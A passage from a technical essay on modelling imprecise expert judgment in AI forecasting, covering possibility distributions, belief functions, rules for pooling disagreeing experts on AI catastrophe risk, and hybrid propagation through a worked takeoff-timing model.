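P(0.1 to 10 years) ≥ 1 − 0 = 1

These are the three statements she started with. Of the three earlier distributions, only the one that is even over speed satisfies them. It gives a probability of 0.56 to the range from 1 to 2 years and 0.83 to the range from 0.5 to 4 years. The distributions that are even over duration and over the logarithm of duration give the first range only 0.11 and 0.30, respectively.

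The possibility and necessity of "at most t years", for each t, also define a p-box, but the p-box is looser than her judgment. For example, a distribution that puts half its weight on a takeoff of nine months and half on a takeoff of three years has a cumulative curve inside the box. Yet it gives no probability to a takeoff of 1 to 2 years, and she is at least 50% sure the takeoff will fall in that range. Dubois and Prade note that such distributions exist, so a modeller who stores only the p-box loses part of what the forecaster said.

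### Belief functions

Lohn's belief and plausibility come from a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of values, called focal sets, without dividing the weight of a set among its members. Each weight m(E) represents evidence that the true value lies somewhere in the set E, and nothing more specific. For an event A,

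belief(A) = sum of m(E) over all focal sets E that lie entirely inside A

plausibility(A) = sum of m(E) over all focal sets E that overlap A

The three focal sets of the takeoff judgment are the forecaster's ranges. Each weight is the increase in her confidence from one range to the next.

| Focal set | Confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 years | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 4 years | 0.8 | 0.3 |
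| 0.1 to 10 years | 1 | 0.2 |

The weight of 0.3 is much less than the probability of a takeoff between 0.5 and 4 years, which is at least 0.8. Dubois and Prade interpret the weight as the probability that the range is all she knows.

No focal set lies entirely below one year, so a takeoff of under one year has belief 0. The two wider sets overlap that event, so its plausibility is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. These figures equal the necessity and possibility from before, as they always do when the focal sets are nested, meaning each one contains the previous one.

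The focal sets for Lohn's die are not nested: "star" has a weight of 1/6, "blank" has 2/6, and "star or blank" has 3/6. The plausibility of a star is 4/6 and that of a blank is 5/6. No possibility distribution can reproduce both figures, because at least one outcome must have degree 1. The modeller could make the sets nested by moving the 1/6 from "star" to "star or blank", but the belief in a star would then fall from 1/6 to 0 even though the bettor has seen a face with a star.

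A consistent forecaster's ranges will usually be nested. Ranges from different forecasters may overlap only partly or not at all, so merging them requires a further method, such as Dempster's rule.

### Converting probabilities into possibilities

A modeller who has a probability distribution for one input may want to convert it to a possibility distribution, so that it has the same form as the imprecise inputs. The possibility distribution must give every event a possibility at least as high as its probability. Among the distributions that meet this condition, the modeller normally wants the tightest one, which has the lowest degrees of possibility.

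Suppose AI able to automate AI research will arrive in 1, 3, 5 or 12 years, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. To find the degree of a date, the modeller adds up the probabilities of all the dates that are no more probable than it, including the date itself:

degree(1 year) = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4

degree(3 years) = 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1

By symmetry, 5 years has degree 1 and 12 years has degree 0.4. A degree of 0.2 for both 1 and 12 years would be too low. The possibility of "1 or 12 years" is the larger of the two degrees, so it would be 0.2, which is less than the event's probability of 0.4.

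Del Acebo, Alizadeh-Q and Hossayni (2020), in *A generalization of the symmetrical and optimal probability-to-possibility transformations*, point out that a modeller could do better by giving equally probable dates different degrees. For example, degrees of 0.4, 1, 0.7 and 0.2 would also cover the probabilities. But so would 0.2, 0.7, 1 and 0.4, and the forecast gives no reason to choose one set over the other.

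The conversion loses information. Arrival within 5 years had a probability of exactly 0.8 but now has necessity 0.6 and possibility 1. Del Acebo and colleagues show that the degrees of possibility can also jump when the probabilities barely change. If the probabilities of 3 and 5 years were 0.31 and 0.29, the degree of possibility of 5 years would drop from 1 to 0.69.

A simpler method divides every probability by the largest one, but it can give an event a possibility lower than its probability. Dubois and Prade give the example of three outcomes with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Dividing by 0.6 gives possibilities of 1, 1/3 and 1/3. The event "second or third outcome" then has a possibility of 1/3 but a probability of 0.4.

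For a continuous quantity, the modeller ranks values by their probability density, so the choice of scale matters again. The takeoff distribution that is even over speed has the same density at all speeds between 0.1 and 1, so each speed has degree 1. The same distribution has a higher density at short durations than at long ones, so converting it on the duration scale gives a 5-year takeoff a degree of 0.11. Both results cover the distribution, but the second is much tighter for long takeoffs.

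The tight conversion also takes the probabilities at face value, which Dubois and Prade question when the probabilities come from a person's bets. Someone who has to name betting odds may divide the weight on each focal set equally among its members, so many different states of knowledge could produce the same odds. For the four arrival dates, the forecaster might have a weight of 0.2 on "3 or 5 years" and 0.8 on "any of the four". Dividing these weights equally gives 0.2/2 + 0.8/4 = 0.3 each for 3 and 5 years, and 0.8/4 = 0.2 each for 1 and 12 years, which are the probabilities she stated.

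Those weights correspond to degrees of 0.8, 1, 1 and 0.8. They are the least informative weights that would lead to her odds, and Dubois and Prade recommend assuming them by default for subjective probabilities. The tight conversion makes more sense for probabilities that come from a large dataset. Most probabilities in AI forecasts are personal judgments, so the looser degrees are the more cautious choice.

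An expert can also give a useful possibility distribution without having a probability distribution. Suppose she says only that takeoff will last between 1 and 10 years and that 2 years is the most likely duration. The modeller draws a triangle in which possibility rises from 0 at 1 year to 1 at 2 years, then falls to 0 at 10 years. Dubois and Prade report that such a triangle covers every probability distribution with the same range and a single peak at the same value. A takeoff of over 6 years has possibility 0.5, so its probability is at most 0.5. Using the same triangle as a probability density would have given a single probability of 0.22, which the expert's two statements do not justify.

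### Fuzzy membership and everyday possibility

Fuzzy membership measures how well a vague word fits something. In Zadeh's example, a person aged 28 fits the word "young" to a degree of about 0.7, even when the person's age is known exactly. If someone learns only that John is young, John's age is uncertain, and Zadeh uses the same 0.7 as the possibility that he is 28.

Similarly, people who knew that a takeoff had lasted exactly 14 months could still disagree about whether to call it "fast". A degree of membership would describe that disagreement, whereas a degree of possibility describes what a forecaster knows about a takeoff whose duration is still unknown.

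In everyday speech, "it is possible that takeoff will last 7 years" usually means only that nobody can rule it out. In this sense the forecaster considers both 7 years and 18 months possible, although she gives 7 years a degree of 0.2 and 18 months a degree of 1. Even a degree of 1 is not evidence for a value, because a person with no information gives every value a degree of 1. Positive support for an event is measured by its necessity.

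People also use "possible" for what someone is able to do. Zadeh gives the example of Hans, who can easily eat three eggs for breakfast but rarely does. Eating three eggs has a possibility of 1, which describes how easily Hans could do it, and a probability of 0.1. Similarly, laboratories might be able to complete a takeoff in six months by using every computer they have, but a forecaster who is confident that they won't use them all could give that duration a low degree of possibility.

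### Do the degrees mean anything?

A number has an operational meaning if some procedure, such as a measurement or a bet, shows what it refers to. *The anatomy of the squizzel* (Cooke, 2004) examines the role of operational definitions in probability and in fuzzy methods. Critics object that degrees of possibility lack an operational meaning. If one person says that a three-year takeoff is possible to degree 0.5 and another says 0.6, it may be unclear what they disagree about.

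The objection has some force against Zadeh's original theory. Given the statement "John is young", he defined the possibility that John is 28 as the degree to which 28 fits the word "young". He called this a "degree of ease" that might have no physical reality. He also wrote that people's intuitions about how possibilities combine were not very reliable, and that the subject needed much empirical work.

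Nested confidence gives the degrees a clearer meaning. In the takeoff judgment, the 0.5 for three years means that the forecaster is at least 50% sure of a range that excludes three years. On Walley's interpretation, she would pay up to £50 for a ticket that pays £100 if takeoff lasts between 1 and 2 years. Someone who gave three years a degree of 0.6 based on the same range would pay at most £40. These degrees imply different prices, so they have as much operational meaning as any other lower and upper probabilities.

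Statisticians can also obtain degrees of possibility from data. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews methods that build a possibility distribution from nested confidence sets with guaranteed error rates. If the statistical model is correct, a 90% confidence set will miss the true value in at most 10% of repeated samples. Values outside that set have degrees of at most 0.1, so the true value will rarely have a degree that low.

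Martin argues that ordinary probabilities cannot give the same protection when there is no prior information. He relies on the false confidence theorem, which Balch and colleagues published in 2019. The theorem concerns methods that turn data into a continuous probability distribution for an unknown quantity. For any such method, there are false statements about the quantity that it will rate as highly probable in almost every sample.

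One example is the statement that the quantity lies outside a very narrow interval. A continuous probability distribution gives the interval little probability, so it gives the statement a probability close to 1 even if the true value is inside. The necessity of the statement is 1 minus the highest degree of possibility in the interval. If the true value is inside and has a high degree of possibility, the necessity is therefore low, however narrow the interval is. Martin maintains that the problem also affects ordinary-looking statements, not only ones like this, which few people may care about.

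These guarantees depend on repeated samples from a known kind of process, and we have none for takeoff. The forecaster's 50% is therefore a personal judgment, which she could test only by making many forecasts and comparing them with outcomes. It still has a definite meaning if she would bet on it. The critics' objection holds if a modeller draws a curve that looks reasonable but cannot say how confident anyone is in its level cuts.

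## How can judgments from experts who disagree be combined?

Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and another puts it at 20%. If they have read the same papers and weighed them slightly differently, the combined figure should lie between the two. But if each expert has evidence that the other has not seen, the combined figure may lie well outside that range.

To combine separate evidence, an analyst has to know where the experts started. Suppose both would have said 1% before they saw their evidence. The first expert's evidence must then be about 17 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, because that is what it takes to move someone from 1% to 15%. The second expert's must be about 25 times as likely. Someone who learned of both pieces of evidence would multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by both figures:

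odds = (1/99) × 17.5 × 24.75 ≈ 4.4, which is a probability of 0.81

If both experts had started at 50%, each would have found evidence against a catastrophe. The starting odds would be 1, and the same calculation would give

odds = 1 × 0.176 × 0.25 ≈ 0.044, which is a probability of 0.042

Combining the same two forecasts can therefore give 0.17, 0.81 or 0.042. People who forecast AI mostly use the same public trends and test results, so much of their evidence overlaps, although someone inside a laboratory may know things that outsiders don't.

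### Experts who share their evidence

The simplest method is a weighted average. With equal weights, 15% and 20% give 0.175.

Logarithmic pooling multiplies the experts' probabilities instead of adding them. The analyst raises each probability to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results for each outcome, and rescales them so that they sum to 1. With two equally weighted experts, the power is one half, which is a square root:

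catastrophe: √(0.15 × 0.20) = 0.173

no catastrophe: √(0.85 × 0.80) = 0.825

pooled probability = 0.173 / (0.173 + 0.825) = 0.174

The two methods nearly agree here, but they give very different results when experts' probabilities differ by a large factor. Lohn contrasts the concerned forecasters' probability of 0.25 for an AI catastrophe with the 0.001 that a group of sceptics gave. The average is 0.13 and the logarithmic pool is 0.018. If the sceptics had said 0.00001, the average would hardly have changed, but the logarithmic pool would have fallen to 0.002. If any expert gives a probability of 0, the logarithmic pool is also 0, however many others disagree.

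Averaging can also make two events look related when every expert thinks they are unrelated. Suppose two experts agree that the arrival of some capability by 2035 and a fast takeoff are unrelated. One gives each event a probability of 0.1, and the other gives each 0.9. The averages are 0.5 for each event and 0.41 for both together, but unrelated events with those individual probabilities would occur together with a probability of only 0.25. Logarithmic pooling avoids this problem here, giving 0.5 for each event and 0.25 for both together.

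Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same articles, partly because it has a property called external Bayesianity. This means that the analyst can pool the experts' judgments and then update on new evidence that all the experts accept, or update each expert's judgment and then pool, and get the same answer. In his brief, Lohn mistakenly says the term means that the order of combining experts does not matter.

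For example, suppose two experts give a catastrophe probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and then everyone learns of evidence that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.25, which the evidence raises to 0.5. If the experts update first, they move to 0.25 and 0.75, and pooling those also gives 0.5. Averaging gives 0.56 if the analyst pools first and 0.5 if the experts update first.

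Lohn's brief also wrongly claims that averaging gives different answers depending on whether the analyst combines A with B and then adds C, or combines A with C and B with C and then merges the results. With experts A, B and C at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, both routes give 0.375. Order does matter for both methods if the analyst gives the two sides equal weight at every step, because the last expert added then counts for half. Fixing the experts' weights at the start solves this problem for both methods.

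An analyst with no basis for weighting the experts can use the envelope of their views, which runs from the lowest lower probability any expert gives to the highest upper probability. The envelope is 0.15 to 0.20 for the first pair of experts and 0.001 to 0.25 for the two groups. This method applies the committee idea behind credal sets to a committee of real experts.

The most extreme experts determine the envelope, so adding experts can never narrow it. Ninety-nine experts at 0.1 and one at 0.9 produce the same envelope as fifty at each value. The analyst could leave out the outlier, but that amounts to giving her a weight of zero. If the experts have separate evidence, the envelope can also exclude the probability that their combined evidence supports, as it does when that probability is 0.81 and their individual judgments range from 0.15 to 0.20.

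### Dempster's rule and Yager's rule

Dempster's rule is a method for combining separate evidence. Lohn introduces it with two witnesses to a murder. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. If she is unreliable, her testimony tells the jury nothing, so the remaining 20% is ignorance and does not count in Mustard's favour. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. There was only one murderer, so the witnesses cannot both be right. If their reliability is independent, the jury can multiply:

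| Who is reliable? | Weight | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | Contradiction |
| Only Mrs Peacock | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | Mustard is guilty |
| Only Miss Scarlett | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Plum is guilty |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | Nothing |

Under Dempster's rule, the jury discards the contradictory weight of 0.60 and divides the rest by the 0.40 that remains. The belief that Mustard is guilty becomes 0.50, and the belief that Plum is guilty becomes 0.375. Under Yager's rule, the jury assigns the 0.60 to ignorance, which leaves beliefs of 0.20 and 0.15. Dempster's rule makes sense if the jury trusts its estimates of reliability and has learned only that at least one witness is wrong. Yager's rule is more cautious and suits a jury that takes the contradiction as a sign that it may have misjudged the witnesses.

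Lohn applies the same rules to AI risk by writing each expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is her certainty that there won't be, and I is her ignorance. The three add up to 1. The belief in a catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I. For two experts, the analyst calculates

catastrophe = C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂

no catastrophe = N₁N₂ + N₁I₂ + I₁N₂

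ignorance = I₁I₂

conflict = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

Dempster's rule divides the first three figures by 1 minus the conflict. Yager's rule adds the conflict to the ignorance.

The two experts who gave 15% and 20% have to say what they mean by the other 85% and 80%. If the remainder is ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. The combined belief in a catastrophe is then 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32, and the plausibility is 1 because neither expert has offered evidence against a catastrophe.

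If each expert assigns all the remaining weight to safety, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. The experts' agreement has a weight of 0.03 for a catastrophe and 0.68 for safety, and their conflict has a weight of 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dempster's rule gives a catastrophe a belief and plausibility of 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule gives it a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

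An analyst might also consider each expert only 30% reliable. She then multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance. The triplets that express certainty of safety become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Dempster's rule: belief to plausibility | Yager's rule: belief to plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.32 to 1 | 0.32 to 1 |
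| Certainty of safety | 0.042 to 0.042 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| Certainty of safety, from experts who are 30% reliable | 0.078 to 0.58 | 0.076 to 0.59 |

The choice of rule hardly matters in the last row because the conflict is only 0.026. What the experts meant by the remainder matters much more. Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers continue to ask for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. This seems good advice whichever rule the analyst uses.

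Lohn notes that Bayes' theorem also gives 0.042, but the calculation with odds showed that this is true only if both experts started at 50%. If experts start at 1% instead, a forecast of 15% is evidence for a catastrophe, and Dempster's rule would wrongly count it as evidence against.

Dempster's rule can also count the same evidence many times. Suppose ten experts base their judgments on the same worrying paper, and each has the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85]. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80, whereas averaging or logarithmic pooling would leave it at 0.15. Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* proposes an alternative for cases where independence is doubtful. The analyst takes the combinations that a generalised form of Dempster's rule allows, keeps those with the least conflict, and chooses the least specific of these.

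Sentz and Ferson (2002) survey many other rules in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*. Lohn admits that no rule is always best, and calls the variety of possible answers an important shortcoming.

### Could the sceptics and the concerned group share a belief?

Lohn suggests that some disagreements about AI risk may be smaller than they look. The sceptics' 0.001 and the concerned group's 0.25 differ by a factor of 250, but he shows that both groups could have the same belief in a catastrophe:

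sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]

concerned group: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]

In this case the groups would see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how strong the evidence against it is and how much they do not know.

The example depends on Lohn's conversion, C / (C + N), which leaves out the ignorance. The concerned group's probability is therefore based on a weight of only 0.002. Splitting the ignorance evenly between C and N would give the sceptics 0.0005 + 0.25, or about 0.25, and the concerned group about 0.50, reducing the gap from 250-fold to twofold.

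In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (1990) offers a third conversion, which treats the weights as a report on evidence that a person must combine with a prior probability. The likelihood of an outcome is the total weight consistent with it. For the sceptics, the likelihoods are 0.5005 for a catastrophe and 0.9995 for safety, so their evidence roughly halves the odds of a catastrophe. For the concerned group, they are 0.9985 and 0.9995, so their evidence leaves the odds almost unchanged.

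| Conversion | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the ignorance | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Split the ignorance evenly | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Pearl's likelihoods with a prior of 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pearl's likelihoods with a prior of 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

With Pearl's method, these triplets could produce a 250-fold gap only if the two groups had very different priors. A group that was 99.8% ignorant would have little reason to say 0.25 unless its prior was about 0.25.

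All of these conversions are open to dispute. The statistician Philippe Smets proposed the even split for making decisions, but it brings back the assumption of equal weights that belief functions were meant to avoid. Pearl objects in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* that nobody has shown what guarantees of good behaviour such decisions would have.

Lohn presents the shared belief only as a mathematical possibility, and the reasons the groups gave count against it. The concerned group was swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow, so Lohn infers that their beliefs would differ. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which suggests that the groups treated ignorance differently too. But nobody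 asked either group for triplets, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from disagreement about evidence.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Zadeh devised the best-known counterexample to Dempster's rule. Two doctors examine a patient. The first gives meningitis a weight of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The only disease that both doctors allow is a tumour, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict is 0.9999, so Dempster's rule gives

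belief in a tumour = 0.0001 / (1 − 0.9999) = 1

The patient certainly has a tumour, according to the rule, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

The result follows if we take the doctors literally. The first gave concussion a weight of exactly 0 and the second gave meningitis exactly 0, so if both are completely reliable, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. Logarithmic pooling gives the same answer for the same reason, so the problem is not limited to belief functions.

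The certainty disappears if the analyst allows even a small chance that a doctor is wrong. If she considers each doctor 99% reliable and moves 1% of the weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a belief of about 0.49 each for meningitis and concussion, and 0.015 for a tumour. This is a good defence of the rule, but it also shows how sensitive the answer is to the doctors' assumed reliability. Reducing it from 100% to 99% lowers the belief in a tumour from 1 to 0.015, and few analysts can judge an expert's reliability that precisely.

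Changing the rule also helps. Yager's rule gives a tumour a belief of 0.0001, but it moves all the conflict to ignorance, so the plausibility of each disease is almost 1. This loses the doctors' one point of agreement, that a tumour is unlikely. *Zadeh Example*, a worked analysis in the statistical language R, models the case in a way that matches the disjunctive rule, which assumes only that at least one doctor is right. The analyst assigns the 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion" instead of treating it as a contradiction. A tumour then has a belief of 0.0001 and a plausibility of 0.02, which is much closer to what the doctors said.

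Bychkova, Bychkov and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, claim that possibility theory removes the problem. They combine the doctors' degrees of possibility by taking the smaller one for each disease, and report a possibility of 1 for meningitis, 1 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour. But these figures do not follow from their rule. The second doctor considers meningitis impossible and the first considers concussion impossible, so the smaller degree is 0 for both. Only a tumour remains, as under Dempster's rule. They would get their figures by taking the larger degree for each disease, which is the possibilistic version of an envelope. The solution therefore comes from assuming that only one doctor need be right, which is not part of possibility theory itself.

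### Pearl's criticism of belief functions

Pearl's objections go beyond the choice of rule. He interprets the belief in a statement as the probability that the available evidence proves it, which differs from the probability that the statement is true. For instance, an engineer deciding whether to replace a part is more interested in how likely the part is to be faulty than in how likely it is that nothing else could explain the breakdown.

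Pearl illustrates the difference with a bet on a sandwich. Mary has made either a ham sandwich or a turkey sandwich. Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin, and Paul will win $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul has a 50% chance whatever the filling is. But his belief that he will win is 0, because neither heads nor tails would guarantee a win while the filling is unknown. If he learns the filling, one side of the coin would guarantee a win, so his belief rises to 0.5 whether the sandwich is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on beliefs could therefore lose money on useless information, because he would pay to learn the filling even though he knew in advance that either answer would affect him in the same way.

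Another of Pearl's examples concerns updating. One of three prisoners will be executed, and each has a probability of 1/3. The first prisoner asks a guard to name one of the other two who will be spared. If the first prisoner is condemned, the guard can name either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. Updating every distribution in the credal set gives the first prisoner a probability of execution between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 whichever name the guard gives, so the prisoner would become more pessimistic merely because the guard answered. The rule replaces ignorance about the guard's choice with a precise figure.

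Glenn Shafer, one of the founders of the theory, answered these criticisms in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992). He points out that the prisoners' puzzle began as a puzzle about ordinary probability. A careless Bayesian who updates on "Carl will be released" also moves from 1/3 to 1/2. She should update on "the guard says that Carl will be released", which requires knowing how the guard chooses names. If he chooses at random, her answer stays at 1/3. If she has no evidence about how he chooses, she has no good Bayesian argument either.

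This reply shows that Bayesians can make the same mistake, but it does not remove the problem with Dempster's rule. A forecaster who knows nothing about the guard can still honestly report an interval from 0 to 1/2. Shafer also proposed limiting the rule's use according to whether the connection between the evidence and the question is permanent or temporary. Pearl replied that he found this distinction hard to define and test. But he found that most participants in the debate shared his main conclusion, and he quoted Smets's warning that using belief functions and Dempster's rule blindly could be "very dangerous indeed".

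Conditional forecasts make the theory particularly difficult to apply to AI. Suppose an expert is 0.9 certain that a catastrophe would follow a fast takeoff and 0.7 certain that it would follow a slow one. Her overall certainty should lie between 0.7 and 0.9. Pearl shows that the usual way of writing such rules as belief functions gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, because the evidence proves a catastrophe only if both rules hold.

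Lohn cites Pearl as a critic who nevertheless agrees that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". The quotation is accurate, but Pearl says in his next sentence that the available methods for integrating evidence cannot use this richness, and that simpler methods based on likelihoods challenge them. Pearl's praise supports asking experts for triplets, but not combining the triplets with Dempster's rule.

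Pearl objected to some uses of belief functions but accepted them for questions about necessity. His 1990 paper gives the example of a construction manager who wants to know how likely it is that shortages will force her to change the design. In 1999, in a message titled *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, he wrote that interpreting belief as a "probability of necessity" had settled his difficulties with the theory. A belief, rather than a probability, may also suit a policymaker who asks how strong the case is that an AI catastrophe will happen, as long as she does not use it as the chance of the catastrophe in a cost-benefit calculation.

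When experts have mostly the same evidence, an analyst could record each expert's triplet and take the envelope, then calculate a logarithmic pool to show where the group's opinion is centred. Dempster's rule would be harder to justify because the analyst would have to show that the experts' evidence was separate and that 50% was a sensible starting point.

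## How do probabilities, intervals and possibilities pass through the same model?

A forecaster may have a probability distribution for one input of a model, a possibility distribution for another and only a range for a third. Hybrid propagation carries each input through the model in its own form, so she doesn't have to turn the range into probabilities without evidence for the weights, or reduce the probability distribution to a range and lose weights she has evidence for. The model's output is then usually an interval of probability instead of a single figure.

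Dubois and Guyonnet (2011), in *Risk-informed decision-making in the presence of epistemic uncertainty*, give another reason to keep probabilities, intervals and possibilities separate. Once a modeller describes her ignorance about one input with a probability distribution, the calculation treats that ignorance the same way as the measured variability of another input.

### The hybrid algorithm

Guyonnet and colleagues published the basic procedure in 2003, and Baudrit, Dubois and Guyonnet (2006), in *Joint propagation and exploitation of probabilistic and possibilistic information in risk assessment*, developed it further. It combines ordinary random sampling with a search for extremes:

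1. Draw one value at random for each precise input.
2. Draw a level between 0 and 1 at random, and take the level cut of every possibilistic input at that level. Each cut is a range of values.
3. Keep the drawn values fixed, let the other inputs take any values in their ranges, and find the smallest and largest outputs that the model can give.
4. Record these two outputs as an interval, and return to step 1.

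After a few thousand rounds, the modeller has a few thousand intervals of equal weight. The belief that the output is below some threshold is the share of intervals entirely below it, and the plausibility is the share at least partly below it. In the 2003 version, the modeller goes through a series of levels for every draw of the precise inputs, and pooling all the intervals gives the same bounds.

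An input for which she has only a range needs no special treatment, because its cut is the same range at every level.

Step 3 is easy if the output only rises or only falls as each imprecise input increases, since its extremes then occur at the ends of the input ranges. In other models, the extremes may occur between the ends. Suppose the loss from a takeoff of D years were (D − 2)², with D between 0.5 and 4. The loss would be 2.25 at the lower end and 4 at the upper end, but 0 at 2 years. A modeller who checked only the ends would report an interval of 2.25 to 4 instead of 0 to 4.

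### Arrival and takeoff in one model

Consider an invented model with two inputs. T is the time until AI able to automate AI research arrives. It is a precise input, with values of 1, 3, 5 and 12 years and probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. D is the takeoff duration, and it is an imprecise input described by the earlier takeoff judgment, whose focal sets are 1 to 2 years (weight 0.5), 0.5 to 4 years (0.3) and 0.1 to 10 years (0.2). Researchers need 6 years from now to finish some essential safety work. The bad event is that takeoff ends before they do:

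T + D < 6

A level drawn at random is above 0.5 with probability 0.5, which gives the range from 1 to 2 years. It falls between 0.2 and 0.5 with probability 0.3, and below 0.2 with probability 0.2, so each range is drawn with a probability equal to its weight. There are only twelve combinations, so we can list them all instead of sampling. Each cell of the table shows when takeoff could end, in years from now.

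| Arrival (probability) | D from 1 to 2 years (0.5) | D from 0.5 to 4 years (0.3) | D from 0.1 to 10 years (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (0.2) | 2 to 3: certainly bad | 1.5 to 5: certainly bad | 1.1 to 11: could be bad |
| 3 years (0.3) | 4 to 5: certainly bad | 3.5 to 7: could be bad | 3.1 to 13: could be bad |
| 5 years (0.3) | 6 to 7: safe | 5.5 to 9: could be bad | 5.1 to 15: could be bad |
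| 12 years (0.2) | 13 to 14: safe | 12.5 to 16: safe | 12.1 to 22: safe |

The weight of a cell is the probability of its row multiplied by the weight of its column. The three cells that are certainly bad give the belief:

belief = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.31

The five cells that could be bad have a total weight of 0.34, so

plausibility = 0.31 + 0.34 = 0.65

The probability that takeoff ends too early therefore lies between 0.31 and 0.65.

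If the forecaster knew only that takeoff would last between 0.1 and 10 years, she would have only the last column, with a weight of 1. After an arrival in 1, 3 or 5 years, takeoff could then end either before or after the safety work is finished. The belief would be 0 and the plausibility 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.80. So the lower bound of 0.31 comes entirely from the weight she gives the two narrower ranges.

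The upper bound of 0.65 is sensitive to small changes in how long the safety work takes. If AI arrives in 5 years and takeoff lasts exactly one year, takeoff ends just as the researchers finish, so the cell for 6 to 7 years counts as safe. If the safety work took one month longer, part of that cell would be bad and the plausibility would jump to 0.80, while the belief would stay at 0.31. The jump is this large because the forecaster describes arrival by four dates and takeoff by three ranges. A finer description would spread the change over many small steps, but the forecaster would have to supply more judgments.

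### Why not sample the range?

It may seem simpler to draw the takeoff duration at random too. Suppose a modeller knows only the range from 0.1 to 10 years, and draws durations from it uniformly. In her simulation, takeoff lasts less than 5 years with a probability of 4.9/9.9, less than 3 years with 2.9/9.9 and less than 1 year with 0.9/9.9. These are the conditions for the bad event when AI arrives in 1, 3 and 5 years, respectively, so

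P(bad) = 0.2 × 0.495 + 0.3 × 0.293 + 0.3 × 0.091 = 0.21

If she instead drew the speed of takeoff uniformly between 0.1 and 10 per year, the same calculation would give 0.76. She is again assuming that all values are equally likely, so the answer depends on whether she measures takeoff by duration or by speed. More draws would estimate 0.21 or 0.76 more accurately, but would not show which is right.

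The error from replacing intervals with independent uniform distributions can grow with the number of inputs. Kreinovich, Kosheleva and Nguyen, in *How to gauge the joint effect of probabilistic, interval, and fuzzy uncertainty*, consider a sum of n quantities, each known only to lie between −1 and 1. The sum can be as large as n, but if the quantities are drawn independently from uniform distributions, its typical size grows only with the square root of n. With 100 inputs, the sum could be 100, yet a simulation would almost never give more than about 35. This is because high draws for some inputs cancel low draws for others, although the modeller can't rule out that all the inputs are high together. A forecaster who adds up her estimates of how long many stages of AI development will take would face this problem if all her estimates were too short for the same reason.

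Converting in the opposite direction, from probabilities to intervals, exaggerates uncertainty. Suppose 100 errors are random and independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their sum has a standard deviation of 5 and will rarely fall outside −10 to 10. But a modeller who replaced each error with a range of two standard deviations either way, −1 to 1, would report −100 to 100 for the sum.

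### Two-loop Monte Carlo

A modeller can safely draw values from a range if they keep the extreme results instead of averaging them. In two-loop Monte Carlo, an outer loop runs through many values of the imprecise inputs. For each set of values, an inner loop draws the precise inputs at random and estimates the probability of the bad event. The lowest and highest estimates are the bounds on that probability. With the invented model and a takeoff of 0.1 to 10 years, the inner loop would give the following results.

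| Takeoff duration tried in the outer loop | Probability of the bad event |
|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.80 |
| From 1 year to just under 3 | 0.50 |
| From 3 years to just under 5 | 0.20 |
| 5 years or more | 0 |

The bounds are 0 and 0.80, as before. If the modeller averaged the four probabilities, weighting each by the length of its range of durations, she would get 0.21 again.

The two methods can disagree because the outer loop fixes one duration for all the arrival dates, while the hybrid algorithm searches the range of durations again for each date. Suppose we ask whether takeoff will end between 6 and 7 years from now. That requires a duration of 5 to 6 years if AI arrives in 1 year, 3 to 4 if it arrives in 3, and 1 to 2 if it arrives in 5. No duration works for more than one of these dates, so two-loop Monte Carlo gives a probability of at most 0.3. The hybrid algorithm gives 0.80,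 because each of the three dates has a duration that works.

The lower figure is right if takeoff duration is fixed but unknown, and too low if duration depends on when takeoff starts. The second case seems more realistic, since laboratories will probably have more computing power in 5 years than in 1, which could make a later takeoff faster.

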